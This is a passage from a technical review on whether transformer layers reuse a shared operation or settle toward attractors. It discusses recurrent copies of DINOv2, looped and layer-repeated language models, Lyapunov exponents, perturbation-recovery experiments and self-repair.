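The team tested the hypothesis by building recurrent copies of the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a model that extracts general-purpose features from images. They call these copies Raptors.

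They first computed the similarity matrix S from 10,000 images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then divided the layers into k contiguous segments with a method they call max-cut. A segment's score is the average of its entries in S, including each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. The algorithm chooses the boundaries that give the highest total score. Suppose four layers form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.5 between pairs. A boundary in the middle scores 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90, while a boundary after the first layer scores 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, so the algorithm picks the middle.

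For DINOv2, this divided the layers into 1–7 and 8–12 with two blocks, and into 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12 with three. With four blocks, layers 1–7 were also split after layer 4.

Each segment then received a single block with the same form as one DINOv2 layer. The three-block copy runs its first block seven times, its second three times, and its third twice, so it still performs twelve steps.

The simplest way to train such a block is teacher forcing. The block receives the original network's true state after layer ℓ and learns to predict the true state after layer ℓ+1. Training is stable because every step starts from a correct state, but the block never learns to handle states that contain its own errors. A three-block copy trained only this way scored 3.9 per cent on ImageNet. Small errors can compound quickly. If each step adds an error of 1 per cent and multiplies the existing error by 1.5,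 the total exceeds 250 per cent after twelve steps.

Jacobs and colleagues therefore combined teacher forcing with training on the copy's own states, and reduced the weight of teacher forcing to zero over the first five passes through the data. This raised accuracy to 72.7 per cent. In a second stage, they connected the blocks and trained the whole copy on its own states from the first layer to the last. With two smaller additions and a retrained classifier, the three-block copy reached 83.0 per cent.

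The table compares the copies with the original and with a smaller DINOv2 model. Segmentation means labelling every pixel by the kind of object it belongs to, and is scored by overlap with the correct regions. Depth estimation means predicting how far away each point in the picture is, and is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) | Depth error |
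|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Four blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Original DINOv2 (base) | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |

In *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, by Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, a copy with two blocks retains 96 per cent of the original's classification accuracy and a copy with three retains 98 per cent, though the conference abstract gives 94 per cent for two blocks. The copies lose more on segmentation and depth. Even with four blocks, a copy retains only 92 per cent of the segmentation score, and the smaller DINOv2 beats every copy on both tasks. These tasks are a harder test of whether a copy reproduces the network's states, because they need accurate states for all parts of the picture, while classification needs one good summary of it.

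#### Replacing layers in the original

The copies are new networks, but Jacobs and colleagues intervened on DINOv2 itself, replacing one, two or three of its layers with other layers from the same network. Accuracy held up when a replacement came from the same segment as the original layer, but collapsed when it came from a different segment.

This is the study's most direct evidence that the original layers perform similar functions. The pattern also fits a hybrid account, in which layers are interchangeable within a stage but not between stages.

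However, layers in the same segment are also closer together on average, and nearby layers might be better substitutes for each other regardless of boundaries. Comparing neighbours within a segment, such as layers 6 and 7, with neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary, such as layers 7 and 8, would separate the effect of the boundary from that of distance. Measuring how much accuracy the model loses when the layer is deleted rather than replaced would also help. If that loss is small, a harmless replacement is little evidence that the two layers do the same thing.

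### What a good recurrent copy can show

The result hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis comes from untrained networks. In small vision transformers, Jacobs and colleagues found that a recurrent copy reproduced the states of an untrained network better than those of a trained one. The layers of an untrained network have separate random weights, so nothing has made them perform the same operation, yet they scored best on the test meant to detect shared operations. Removing the untrained network's bypass connections lowered the score only slightly, so the similarity these connections automatically create between neighbouring states does not fully explain the result.

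The team concluded that block structure comes partly from the architecture and partly from training, and they have some evidence for the role of training. When they trained networks with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random, layers became more similar and recurrent copies became more accurate, except at the highest skipping rates, where training itself went wrong. This makes sense because a layer whose predecessor may be missing has to work on states from several depths. Recurrent copies of another network stayed accurate until that network began to overfit its training images, and then got worse.

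The copies also use a small network that converts the number of the layer being imitated into three vectors that rescale the block's activity. The block can therefore behave differently at step 3 and step 6 even when it receives the same state, which makes the copy a non-autonomous system. When Jacobs's team added this signal, accuracy rose from 72.7 to 75.2 per cent, so most of the performance at that point did not depend on it. Jastrzębski's team similarly found that their shared blocks worked badly until each repetition had its own normalisation. In both cases the evidence supports one adjustable operation better than strictly identical steps.

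The tolerance in the definition also matters. Jacobs and colleagues report that the copies' states mostly have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is loose for a claim that the copies reproduce the original's trajectory. The match is closer in the final layer, which provides the classifier's input.

This bears on their argument about simplicity. Levin complexity measures a computation by the length of a program for it plus the logarithm of the program's running time. An exact recurrent copy of DINOv2 with three blocks would have about a quarter of the parameters of the original twelve layers and take equally long to run, so it would give DINOv2 a much shorter description. But the proof requires a tolerance of zero, and none of the copies comes close.

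Even a perfect copy would not settle whether DINOv2's layers perform the same operation, because different processes can produce the same states, as Systems A and C did. The copies show that a largely recurrent network can do most of what DINOv2 does on natural images. But their weights were trained from scratch, so they don't show that DINOv2's own layers implement that network.

### Converting language models to shared layers

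Starting from a model's existing weights brings the test closer to the original model. If its middle layers already perform much the same operation, they should be easy to convert into a loop.

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three models of about a billion parameters: TinyLlama, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2. Each converted model has a prelude P that runs once, a recurrent block R that runs r times, and a coda C that runs once:

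e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r

output = C(s(r))

The starting state s(0) is random noise. The block receives the prelude's output e on every pass (input injection), and a new linear layer combines e with the current state.

For the 22-layer TinyLlama, the team used layers 1–4 as the prelude, 11–18 as the recurrent block and 19–22 as the coda, and discarded layers 5–10. This kept about 73 per cent of the non-embedding parameters. They then continued training, randomly varying the number of passes through the recurrent block, and found it more efficient to increase the average number gradually.

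The original weights were a useful starting point. McLeish and colleagues trained two looped models for 120 billion tokens, one starting from Llama 3.2 layers and the other from random weights. The Llama-based model soon had a lower loss and kept it. Extrapolating the loss curves, they estimated that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. After 1,000 training steps, the Llama-based model already scored higher on HellaSwag when given more passes, while the other model scored barely above chance.

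This is weaker evidence for recurrence than it looks, because layers trained on trillions of tokens would be a better starting point than random numbers for almost any language model, looped or not. A more relevant result is that the looped models did better on maths problems than the original model trained further without a loop, for the same amount of training computation. So trained layers can learn to work as a loop, although they may have learned a new way of working in the process.

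*Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, a 2024 paper by Bae and colleagues, keeps the depth of the original model and shares layers across two or three repetitions. Each repetition has its own low-rank adapter, a small correction to the shared weights. Repetition i uses W + A(i)B(i) in place of the shared matrix W, where A(i) is tall and narrow and B(i) is short and wide. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 32,768 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 4.2 million in W. McLeish and colleagues report that the method needed these adapters to recover the original performance, and that performance fell with more repetitions. Even after retraining, the repetitions in this design worked better with slightly different weights.

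According to Sukthanker and Cameron, every successful conversion so far has used tens of billions of tokens of retraining. McLeish's team used about 50 billion, which is far too many for a minor adjustment but less than 2 per cent of the 3 trillion on which TinyLlama had originally trained. The middle layers evidently don't work as a loop without substantial retraining, though they are much closer to doing so than random layers are.

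Training a model to loop can make it perform worse when it runs its layers only once. *One Model, Two Paths* (Shen, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports this effect in a pretrained model adapted to do both. Training on the looped and single-pass outputs together greatly reduced the damage while keeping the benefit of the loop. The conflict suggests that the best weights for a single pass differ from those for repetition, even in the middle of the network.

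### Repeating layers without retraining

Retraining a model may change what its layers do, but repeating layers in an unchanged model avoids this problem. In the toy example, repeating a step brought System A closer to its target and made the other two systems overshoot. If repeating layers helped, that would therefore be some evidence that the model refines its result by reusing an operation.

Simply repeating layers usually harms a model's performance. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated a group of middle layers in language models without changing any weights. Running the group six times in this simple way lowered average accuracy across 16 tasks by 17.7 percentage points, to 37.9 per cent.

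There are exceptions. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that simply repeating layers 18–22 of Qwen3-8B improved its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Repeating or skipping a group that included layers from both sides of layer 6 caused a collapse, and the similarity between states also changed sharply at that layer. This boundary resembles those in DINOv2, but the evidence comes from one model and one benchmark.

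*From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating middle layers improved models more consistently when the models had gained layers during training. That training may have made the layers easier to reuse.

#### Smaller steps instead of more steps

Chen and colleagues explain the harm by treating a group of layers g as one step along a continuous path. If the step from x to g(x) covers one unit of time, K plain passes cover K units. But the later layers learned to receive the state after one unit. Their method therefore divides the single unit into K smaller steps:

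x(k+1) = x(k) + (1/K)(g(x(k)) − x(k))

It then averages the result with the ordinary output g(x), to stay close to what the later layers expect.

System A shows how this differs from plain repetition. Starting from 4, one normal step gives 6 and a second gives 7. With K = 2, the first small step moves halfway from 4 to 6, reaching 5. A normal step from 5 would reach 6.5, so the second small step moves halfway there and ends at 5.75. Together, the small steps are meant to cover about the same distance as one normal step, so success with this method is not evidence that the model benefits from performing an operation more times.

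The theory also doesn't fully explain why smaller steps should improve the model's answers. They follow the continuous path more accurately, but the model never followed that path, and its later layers were trained on the output of the single large step.

Some of the gains are real, but they are small. The largest was on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose MMLU-Pro accuracy rose from 57.1 to 59.8 per cent. Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by less than that, and 6 got worse. The most convincing result is for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, because the researchers fixed the settings before testing it. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points on all eight benchmarks. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports modest gains from a method that blends the outputs of successive passes.

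The number of layers in the loop mattered more than these small gains might suggest. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, with two small steps and no retraining.

| Layers in the loop | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 | −27.73 |

When the loop contains the whole network, the second step starts from the average of the embedding and the final state. The first layer has never received a similar input, so the collapse is unsurprising. The small losses at six and twelve layers are harder to interpret, since they could come from unfamiliar states or from layers performing operations that should happen only once.

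A mixture-of-experts layer may perform a different computation when it is repeated, even though its weights are the same. Each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. On a second pass the state is slightly different, so the layer may select different experts. Chen's team repeated each layer separately and reused the experts it selected on the first pass. With this change, repeating layers in the Moonlight model raised its score on a science benchmark by 0.51 points instead of lowering it by 1.45, but the same change made another model worse on one task.

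#### Comparisons with an unlooped twin

Extra training may improve a model even without a loop, so comparing a looped model with its starting model can't show whether the loop helps. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore trained an unlooped counterpart to each looped model on the same data in the same order. They also compared the looped model with the best result an unlooped model could achieve using the same amount of computation to answer.

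These are some of their comparisons with the twin, or with the original model where there was no training. A smaller p makes it harder to attribute the difference to chance. MATH-500 and GSM8K are both sets of maths problems.

| Model and training | Benchmark | Without loop (%) | With loop (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | GSM8K | 89.4 | 91.4 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | MATH-500 | 76.0 | 76.6 | 0.74 |
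| Qwen3.5-0.8B, short | Average of both | 44.2 | 48.3 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, short | Average of both | 82.7 | 82.3 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, short | Average of both | 86.5 | 85.9 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, long | Average of five benchmarks | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0.98 |

Only the smallest model clearly benefited. The 4B model didn't improve, even though the five benchmarks were hard enough to leave room for it, since the 9B model scored 7.9 points higher on them. From that gap, Sukthanker and Cameron estimated that a loop would need to add about 2.5 points at 4B to justify its extra computation. The confidence interval around the loop's measured effect was only ±1.1 points.

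Part of the loop's benefit in the 0.8B model came from helping it finish rather than from better reasoning, because this model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. A rule that cuts off the reasoning in time to write an answer raised the unlooped model from 43.9 to 54.2 per cent, above the looped model without the rule. When both had the rule, the looped model still led, with 56.5 per cent. With three times as much fine-tuning as well, it led by 64.1 to 60.1 per cent. The loop therefore has some benefit at this size beyond helping the model finish, and the benefit also held in the test of equal computation.

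In longer training on ordinary text, the second pass in the 0.8B and 4B models began to improve on the first within 25 to 50 million tokens. The looped model overtook its ordinary twin on held-out text after about 500 million tokens, but it never caught up with a twin given equal training computation within the experiment's 5.2 billion tokens. The comparison with the ordinary twin is more relevant to what layers do, because the equal-computation comparison tests whether looping is an efficient use of computation.

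The studies also disagree about which layers can serve as a loop. Chen and colleagues found that the best position was usually near the middle, though in some small models it was slightly past the quarter mark, and they recommend centring the loop at 45 to 60 per cent of the depth. Sukthanker and Cameron searched for the best loop in the larger Qwen3.5 models and found it in eight layers near the start. Loops that began in the middle made predictions worse. The studies used different models and methods of repetition, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to claim that transformers in general have a reusable operation in their middle layers.

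A loop could add nothing even if the layers do the same job. System A also gains little from another step once it is near its target. If the larger models have already brought their states close to a stable point, another pass would change those states little. Chen and colleagues doubt this explanation. They tried methods designed to reach a fixed point faster, and none reliably did better than their simpler small steps. They take this as a sign that the looped layers are not contractive in any useful sense.

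## Whether the forward pass settles

Chen and colleagues looked for a fixed point by running the same layers again. An ordinary forward pass runs each layer only once, so evidence that it settles has to come from how the state changes with depth and responds to a disturbance. Researchers often describe both in terms of differential equations, with depth in place of time.

### Depth as time

A differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) gives the speed and direction in which a state x is moving at each moment. The simplest way to follow one on a computer is Euler's method, which moves in a straight line for a short time Δ and then looks up the direction again:

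x(t + Δ) ≈ x(t) + Δ · f(x(t), t)

With Δ = 1, this has the same form as a transformer layer, which adds a function of the current state to that state. In Farid's version of this reading, tokens are particles, their vectors are positions, and attention is the force between the particles.

Any residual network can be written as a discretized differential equation, so writing a trained model this way reveals nothing about it. The description is useful only if the layers stay close to a smooth path. In *Do Residual Neural Networks Discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) studied networks in which each layer's contribution is divided by the number of layers. They showed that the gap between such a network and its differential equation may not vanish with depth unless neighbouring layers also compute similar functions. They also proved that training preserves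 this smoothness in networks with linear layers and a small enough initial loss, but the proof does not cover transformers. An abrupt change of function between two stages would violate the smoothness condition.

Large steps can also make a network diverge even when its differential equation settles. The equation dx/dt = −λx moves every state towards 0 if λ is positive. An Euler step with Δ = 1 multiplies the state by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5, each step halves the state. If λ is 2.5, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so it jumps back and forth across 0 and lands farther away each time. A theorem about the differential equation therefore doesn't automatically apply to the layers.

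### Attractors and exponents over a few dozen layers

An attractor of an update F is a set A of states that F maps onto itself and that nearby states approach:

distance(Fⁿ(x), A) → 0 as n → ∞

Here Fⁿ means n applications of F, and x is any state that starts close enough to A. An ordinary transformer has neither a single F nor unlimited steps. A practical substitute compares an undisturbed run, with states x(l), to a run that someone disturbs at layer l, with states x̃(l). The layers from l to the last layer L contract small disturbances if there is a number c below 1 such that, for all of them,

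‖x̃(L) − x(L)‖ ≤ c ‖x̃(l) − x(l)‖

The number of layers limits how far weak contraction can shrink a disturbance. If each of 32 layers shrinks it by 5 per cent, 19 per cent remains. If each shrinks it by only 1 per cent, 72 per cent remains, which few people would call a return.

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures the same thing as an average rate. The Jacobian DF_l of layer l is the matrix that turns a very small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. Over K layers, the exponent is

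Λ_K = (1/K) log σ_max(DF_(K−1) ⋯ DF_0)

where σ_max is the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. A negative exponent means that every very small disturbance ends up shorter. A positive one means that at least one ends up longer. In the toy example from the first section, the exponent over four steps is log 0.5, or −0.69, for System A (which halves its distance to 8), about 0.10 for System B (the pipeline) and 0 for System C (which only adds).

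A useful network can't strongly shrink the differences between all its states. An ordinary transformer receives its input only as the starting state, so if all starting states ended up in the same place, the output would not depend on the input. Theory about untrained networks also suggests this. Farid reviews work on wide networks with random weights, where a single factor determines whether two nearby inputs converge or separate. Over 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the original difference to less than a thirty-thousandth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it almost 14,000 times. Very deep networks train well only when the factor is close to 1.

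Storm and colleagues (2023) computed finite-time Lyapunov exponents for trained classifiers and found ridges of strong stretching between the classes. So if the forward pass settles, it plausibly settles toward one of many attractors, pulling together inputs that should give the same result and pushing apart inputs that should not.

### The undisturbed path

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's state before every attention and MLP operation in Llama 3.1 8B, 64 states in all, for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The distance between successive states stayed fairly constant in the early layers and grew most in the last third of the model, yet their cosine similarity rose with depth.

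Later steps can be longer and still turn the stream less, because the stream itself gets longer. A step of length 20 at right angles to a stream of length 100 turns it by about 11 degrees, while a perpendicular step of length 40 turns a stream of length 400 by less than 6 degrees. The vectors in Llama therefore don't settle, although their directions might.

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each of the stream's 4,096 entries against its rate of change. Each entry traced about 11 loops on average, and the researchers likened these loops to unstable periodic orbits. But any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls traces loops on such a plot, so the loops show only that individual entries oscillate. They don't establish that the state as a whole keeps returning to the same cycle.

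Jacobs and colleagues found that vectors also lengthen steadily in vision transformers. They concluded from this that the vectors themselves don't converge, so they analysed the vectors' directions instead, mostly in the largest version of DINOv2. The cosine between a token's direction and its final direction rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 1 in the late layers. The cosine must equal 1 at the last layer, so only the levelling-off is informative. Images from five classes also ended in compact regions that depended on the class, which they call angular attractors, but a pipeline that produced good features would group images by class too.

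The levelling-off also depends on the kind of token. DINOv2 has one token for each patch of the image, a class token that summarises the image, and a few registers, which are extra tokens with no patch of their own. The registers approach their final directions first and the patches follow, but the class token turns sharply in the last layers, so it settles last, if at all.

#### Fewer directions of movement

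Jacobs and colleagues also found that the late updates are confined to a few directions. For each layer, they collected the tokens' changes of direction in a matrix U and calculated its stable rank, ‖U‖_F²/‖U‖_2², which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank fell to about six in the final phase, while the patch tokens increasingly moved together.

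A low stable rank is compatible with convergence to a low-dimensional attractor but doesn't require one. If every token kept moving in the same direction at the same speed, the stable rank would be 1 and nothing would settle. Stable rank also gives little weight to weak directions. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of size 1 has a stable rank of only 2.

The team then fitted a single linear map from each layer's average direction to the next layer's, separately for each kind of token. The eigenvalues were just inside the unit circle, which would mean weak contraction, but the fit used undisturbed runs. In the toy example, the distances from 8 are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 in both System A and System C. A fit would give both a multiplier of 0.5, even though System C never corrects a disturbance.

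#### Tokens that should merge but don't

Mathematical models of attention predict another form of settling, in which the tokens merge. If each token moves towards a weighted average of the others, the tokens gather into clusters and, in the simplest cases, into a single point. Farid reviews the proofs of this and compares the prediction with GPT-2 by scaling every token's vector to length 1 and measuring the length of their average. That length is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are spread evenly in all directions.

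With random weights, the value rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over GPT-2's twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The theory leaves out the MLPs and the learned attention weights, and Farid has not tested which omission explains the difference. In the theory, tokens can also stay in several clusters for an exponentially long time before merging, so a state that hardly moves in the last few layers could be in such a temporary arrangement rather than at a resting point.

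### Knocking the state off its path

Disturbing two systems can reveal differences between them that don't show when they are left alone. Fernando and Guitchounts found the two directions in which Llama's recorded states vary most and laid a grid of points, typically ten by ten, over the plane those directions define. They then ran one prompt repeatedly, each time replacing the state at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with a grid point converted back into 4,096 numbers. Arrows on their plots show where the next twelve half-layers moved the new state.

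In the preprint, recovery was most robust after jumps at layers 7, 15 and 23, and poor after jumps at layers 0 and 31. In the conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts report that the state was pulled back towards the original after jumps at layers 0 and 7, but moved elsewhere after jumps at later layers. The results match for layer 7 and the latest layers but conflict for layers 0, 15 and 23. Both versions describe attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers. Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary in the conference version.

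Even a clear return to the old path on these plots would be hard to interpret. Moving the state to a grid point sets its position in the other 4,094 dimensions to the average, and the plots do not show how it changes in those dimensions afterwards. The state could rejoin its old path in the plane while remaining far from it in the other dimensions. Layer 31 is also Llama's last layer, so a state that jumps there has almost no time to recover.

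Jacobs and colleagues used smaller disturbances, adding random noise to a state in DINOv2 at one layer. They measured 1 minus the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed directions at the end of the forward pass. The average disturbed path bent back towards the original one, and they concluded that the trajectories correct themselves.

Their account of how this depends on depth is inconsistent. According to the caption of the relevant figure, the effect on patch tokens is smaller when more layers remain, as self-correction predicts. According to the main text, it is instead smaller when the noise enters later. For the class token, late noise had a larger effect. This fits self-correction better than the main text's pattern for patches does, since fewer layers remain to correct late noise. But it also fits the researchers' explanation that the class token gathers information from the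 whole image near the end.

### How growth can look like recovery

The main text's version has a simple explanation that involves no correction. The stream is longer in later layers, so noise of a fixed size turns it less. Growth after the disturbance can also reduce the angle. Suppose that a disturbance of length 10 is at right angles to a stream of length 100. The cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed states is

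100/√(100² + 10²) ≈ 0.995

The following layers then lengthen the stream to 400 in its original direction and leave the disturbance alone. The cosine becomes

400/√(400² + 10²) ≈ 0.9997

It has moved closer to 1, although the disturbance still has length 10 and nothing has contracted.

System C shows the same effect. Adding 1 to its state after the first step changes 4 to 5, an error of 25 per cent. The system ends at 8.5 instead of 7.5, an error of 13 per cent. The relative error almost halves even though the system's updates don't depend on its state.

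The smaller angle matters in practice because transformer layers normalise the stream before using it, so a disturbance affects them less when it makes up a smaller share of the stream. A growing stream can therefore protect the output from early errors. But this protection doesn't require the later layers to respond to the error, as an attractor would. A rising cosine is evidence of active correction only if it rises faster than it would from growth alone.

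#### Following an injected concept

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used a second measure that growth does not affect. They studied whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can tell when someone has altered its internal state. To alter it, they took a vector v associated with a concept, such as "dust" or "betrayal", and added it to the stream at the tokens of one sentence. They then tracked the cosine between the altered and original streams, and the length of the difference along the injected direction:

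projection = (x̃(l) − x(l)) · v/‖v‖

The cosine returned towards 1, and the projection decayed roughly exponentially over the layers. Growth alone would leave the projection unchanged, so it can't explain this decay. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

The layers could also have turned the disturbance in another direction. Suppose it starts with length 10 along v, and later layers turn it into a vector of length 30 perpendicular to both v and the stream. Its projection onto v falls from 10 to 0. If the stream meanwhile grows from 100 to 400, the cosine rises from 0.995 to 0.997. Both changes look like recovery, but the disturbance has tripled in length. Ruling this out requires the length of the whole difference, ‖x̃(l) − x(l)‖, which Hahami and colleagues did not measure.

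Their other experiments show that the effect of the injection persists. When they asked the model which of ten sentences contained the injected vector, it chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time after injections in early layers. In a version with five sentences, they injected at layer 2 and checked which sentence gained the most attention from the final token. In all 32 heads of layer 3, it was always the injected sentence. The logit lens, applied at the final token, gave the right answer 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent by layer 12 and 72 per cent by layer 20. So the injection's effect on the answer grew at the final token while the original vector faded at the injected sentence.

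When the vector was injected at layers 11 to 20, the model's answers were no better than guesses. Hahami and colleagues attribute this partly to there being too few layers left to turn the signal into an answer. That fits better than their other explanation, the same weakening, because a late injection passes through fewer layers and more of it should survive. The injected vector is also small compared with the residual stream, which has a larger norm in late layers.

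### Layers that stretch more after training

Farid measured stretching directly in two small language models, using checkpoints that their developers saved during training. The models were Pythia 70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia 160M, which has 12. For each layer, Farid estimated σ_l, the largest singular value of the Jacobian, and subtracted the growth of the stream:

relative exponent = log σ_l − log(‖x(l+1)‖/‖x(l)‖)

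This correction accounts for the stream's growth. If the stream grows from length 100 to 400 while a disturbance keeps its length, the relative exponent is −log 4, or about −1.39. The disturbance's shrinking share of the stream therefore counts as contraction, as it does with the cosine.

Even so, every layer became more expansive during training. In Pythia 70M, the average relative exponent started at 0.75 and ended at 2.32. Pythia 160M started lower, at 0.59, and reached 2.17. An exponent of 2.17 means that a layer can make some very small disturbances almost nine times larger relative to the stream.

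The full stack stretched disturbances much less than its separate layers would suggest. Its exponent per layer, without the correction for growth, rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one. The disturbances that one layer stretches most are usually not the ones the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might multiply the first coordinate by 4 and divide the second by 4, and the next might do the reverse. Each layer would have an exponent of 1.39, but together they would return every disturbance to its original length.

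Farid summarises this by dividing the logarithm of the full stack's largest stretch by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' largest stretches. The ratio would be 1 if the direction each layer stretches most came out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. In Pythia 160M, it fell from 0.52 to 0.22 during training.

The published averages also make it possible to correct the full stack for growth. In the trained Pythia 160M, the average per layer is about 2.64 (0.58/0.22) before the correction and 2.17 after it, so growth accounts for about 0.47 per layer. Subtracting that from the stack's 0.58 leaves 0.11. The same calculation for the untrained model leaves about 0.17. Rounding makes the 0.11 uncertain, but there is no sign that training made the whole pass more expansive relative to the stream.

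The growth in the individual layers makes this result look harder to reconcile with the recovery experiments than it is. Farid's exponent describes the most stretched direction, whereas Jacobs's team used random ones. If a layer with 10,000 directions multiplies one of them by 9 and halves the rest, its exponent is 2.2, yet a typical random disturbance shrinks to about 51 per cent of its original length.

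| Study | Disturbance | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts (Llama 3.1 8B) | Jump to a point on a plane | Movement in that plane | Return from some layers, but the two versions disagree about which |
| Jacobs and colleagues (DINOv2) | Random noise at one layer | Angle to the undisturbed direction | Average path bends back |
| Hahami and colleagues (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | Concept vector at one sentence | Cosine, and length along the injected vector | Cosine returns towards 1, and the length decays |
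| Farid (Pythia 70M and 160M) | Very small change in the most stretched direction | Stretching by each layer and by the stack | Layers stretch more after training, the stack only moderately |

The studies also disturbed different tokens. Farid's calculation allows every token in a 16-token prompt to change, while Hahami and colleagues changed the tokens of one sentence. When only one sentence is changed, attention can bring in information from the intact rest of the prompt and restore part of what the disturbance changed. This recovery might fail if the other tokens were disturbed too.

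Farid's evidence is also limited, because it comes from eight short prompts and two models far smaller than Llama. But it counts against the simplest version of the settling account, in which each layer shrinks every small disturbance. None of the recovery experiments tested enough directions to counter this evidence.

### Repair without return

A model can also recover its prediction after losing one of its parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer's contribution was removed from a language model, a later layer often compensated, which is known as self-repair. Researchers detect it by comparing a component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the right token's score, with how much that score falls when the component is removed and the later layers respond. If a head adds 5 points to the score but removing it lowers the score by only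 3, the later layers have made up for 2.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads and found self-repair across several model families and sizes on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes more than replacing the lost effect. They traced part of the repair to the final normalisation and part to small groups of MLP neurons.

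When a head is removed, the final normalisation can restore some of the lost score even if no later layer changes its output. Suppose the final state is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the right token's score is the first entry divided by the length, or 0.6. If a head that supplied 3 of the 6 is removed, the state becomes (3, 8), which has length 8.54. The score is then 0.35, whereas dividing by the original length would give 0.30, so the normalisation restores about a sixth of the loss.

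The neurons work through what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. McGrath's team had found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the leading token. Suppose they remove 40 per cent of the support that earlier layers give that token. If that support is 10 points, 6 remain. If a missing head reduces it to 5, 3 remain, so the loss is 3 points instead of 5. This shrinks a difference, as contraction would, but only along the direction that supports one token.

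The claim that the state returns to an attractor is stronger, because it concerns the whole state. Consider a backup head that writes 5 into the first entry of the state whenever that entry is empty. If the main head normally produces (5, 0), deleting it leaves (0, 0), and the backup restores (5, 0). But if someone changes the state to (5, 3), the backup does nothing and the state doesn't return to (5, 0), even though the system can fully repair the loss of the main head.

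Conversely, the answer can recover while the state stays different. A backup head might write a different vector that raises the same token's score. Measuring only that score would show a full repair, even though the state had not returned to its original path.

How much the later layers compensate for a deletion also depends on the model. They partly compensated in the table transformers that Rezaei Balef and colleagues studied, but hardly at all in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues found that the layers in that half depend little on one another, so a small loss after a deletion there is not evidence that the state returns to its path.

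## Transformers that reuse their layers by design

Researchers can run the block of a looped transformer for hundreds of passes and check whether its state stops changing, which isn't possible in an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers. Any stages or refinement they find must be compatible with reusing the same weights on every pass.

### A loop with an entrance and an exit

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) traces layer reuse to 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams briefly proposed a network whose layers all have the same weights. In 2019, Dehghani and colleagues published the Universal Transformer, which repeats one transformation at every depth and can stop earlier for some tokens than for others.

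In the same year, Bai, Kolter and Koltun proposed deep equilibrium models, which have no set number of layers. These models use a block f that takes a state z and an input x. If repeating f leads to a fixed point, the model needs only a z* that satisfies z* = f(z*, x). A numerical solver can search for z* directly, and training doesn't have to store the solver's intermediate states.

Many recent looped language models repeat only their middle layers. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one such model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers (the prelude), a looped block of four layers, and two closing layers (the coda). With 32 passes through the block, its eight stored layers become 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 virtual layers. The number of passes varied randomly during training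 and averaged 32.

This layout is partly based on the stage account. Geiping and colleagues justify it with evidence that the first and last layers of ordinary language models differ noticeably from the middle ones. A model with a prelude and a coda has an opening and a closing stage by design, so whether the computation happens in stages is an open question only inside the repeated block.

### Why the input has to come back

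Huginn's block receives the prelude's output on every pass. Geiping and colleagues compare this input injection to gradient descent, which has to use the data at every step.

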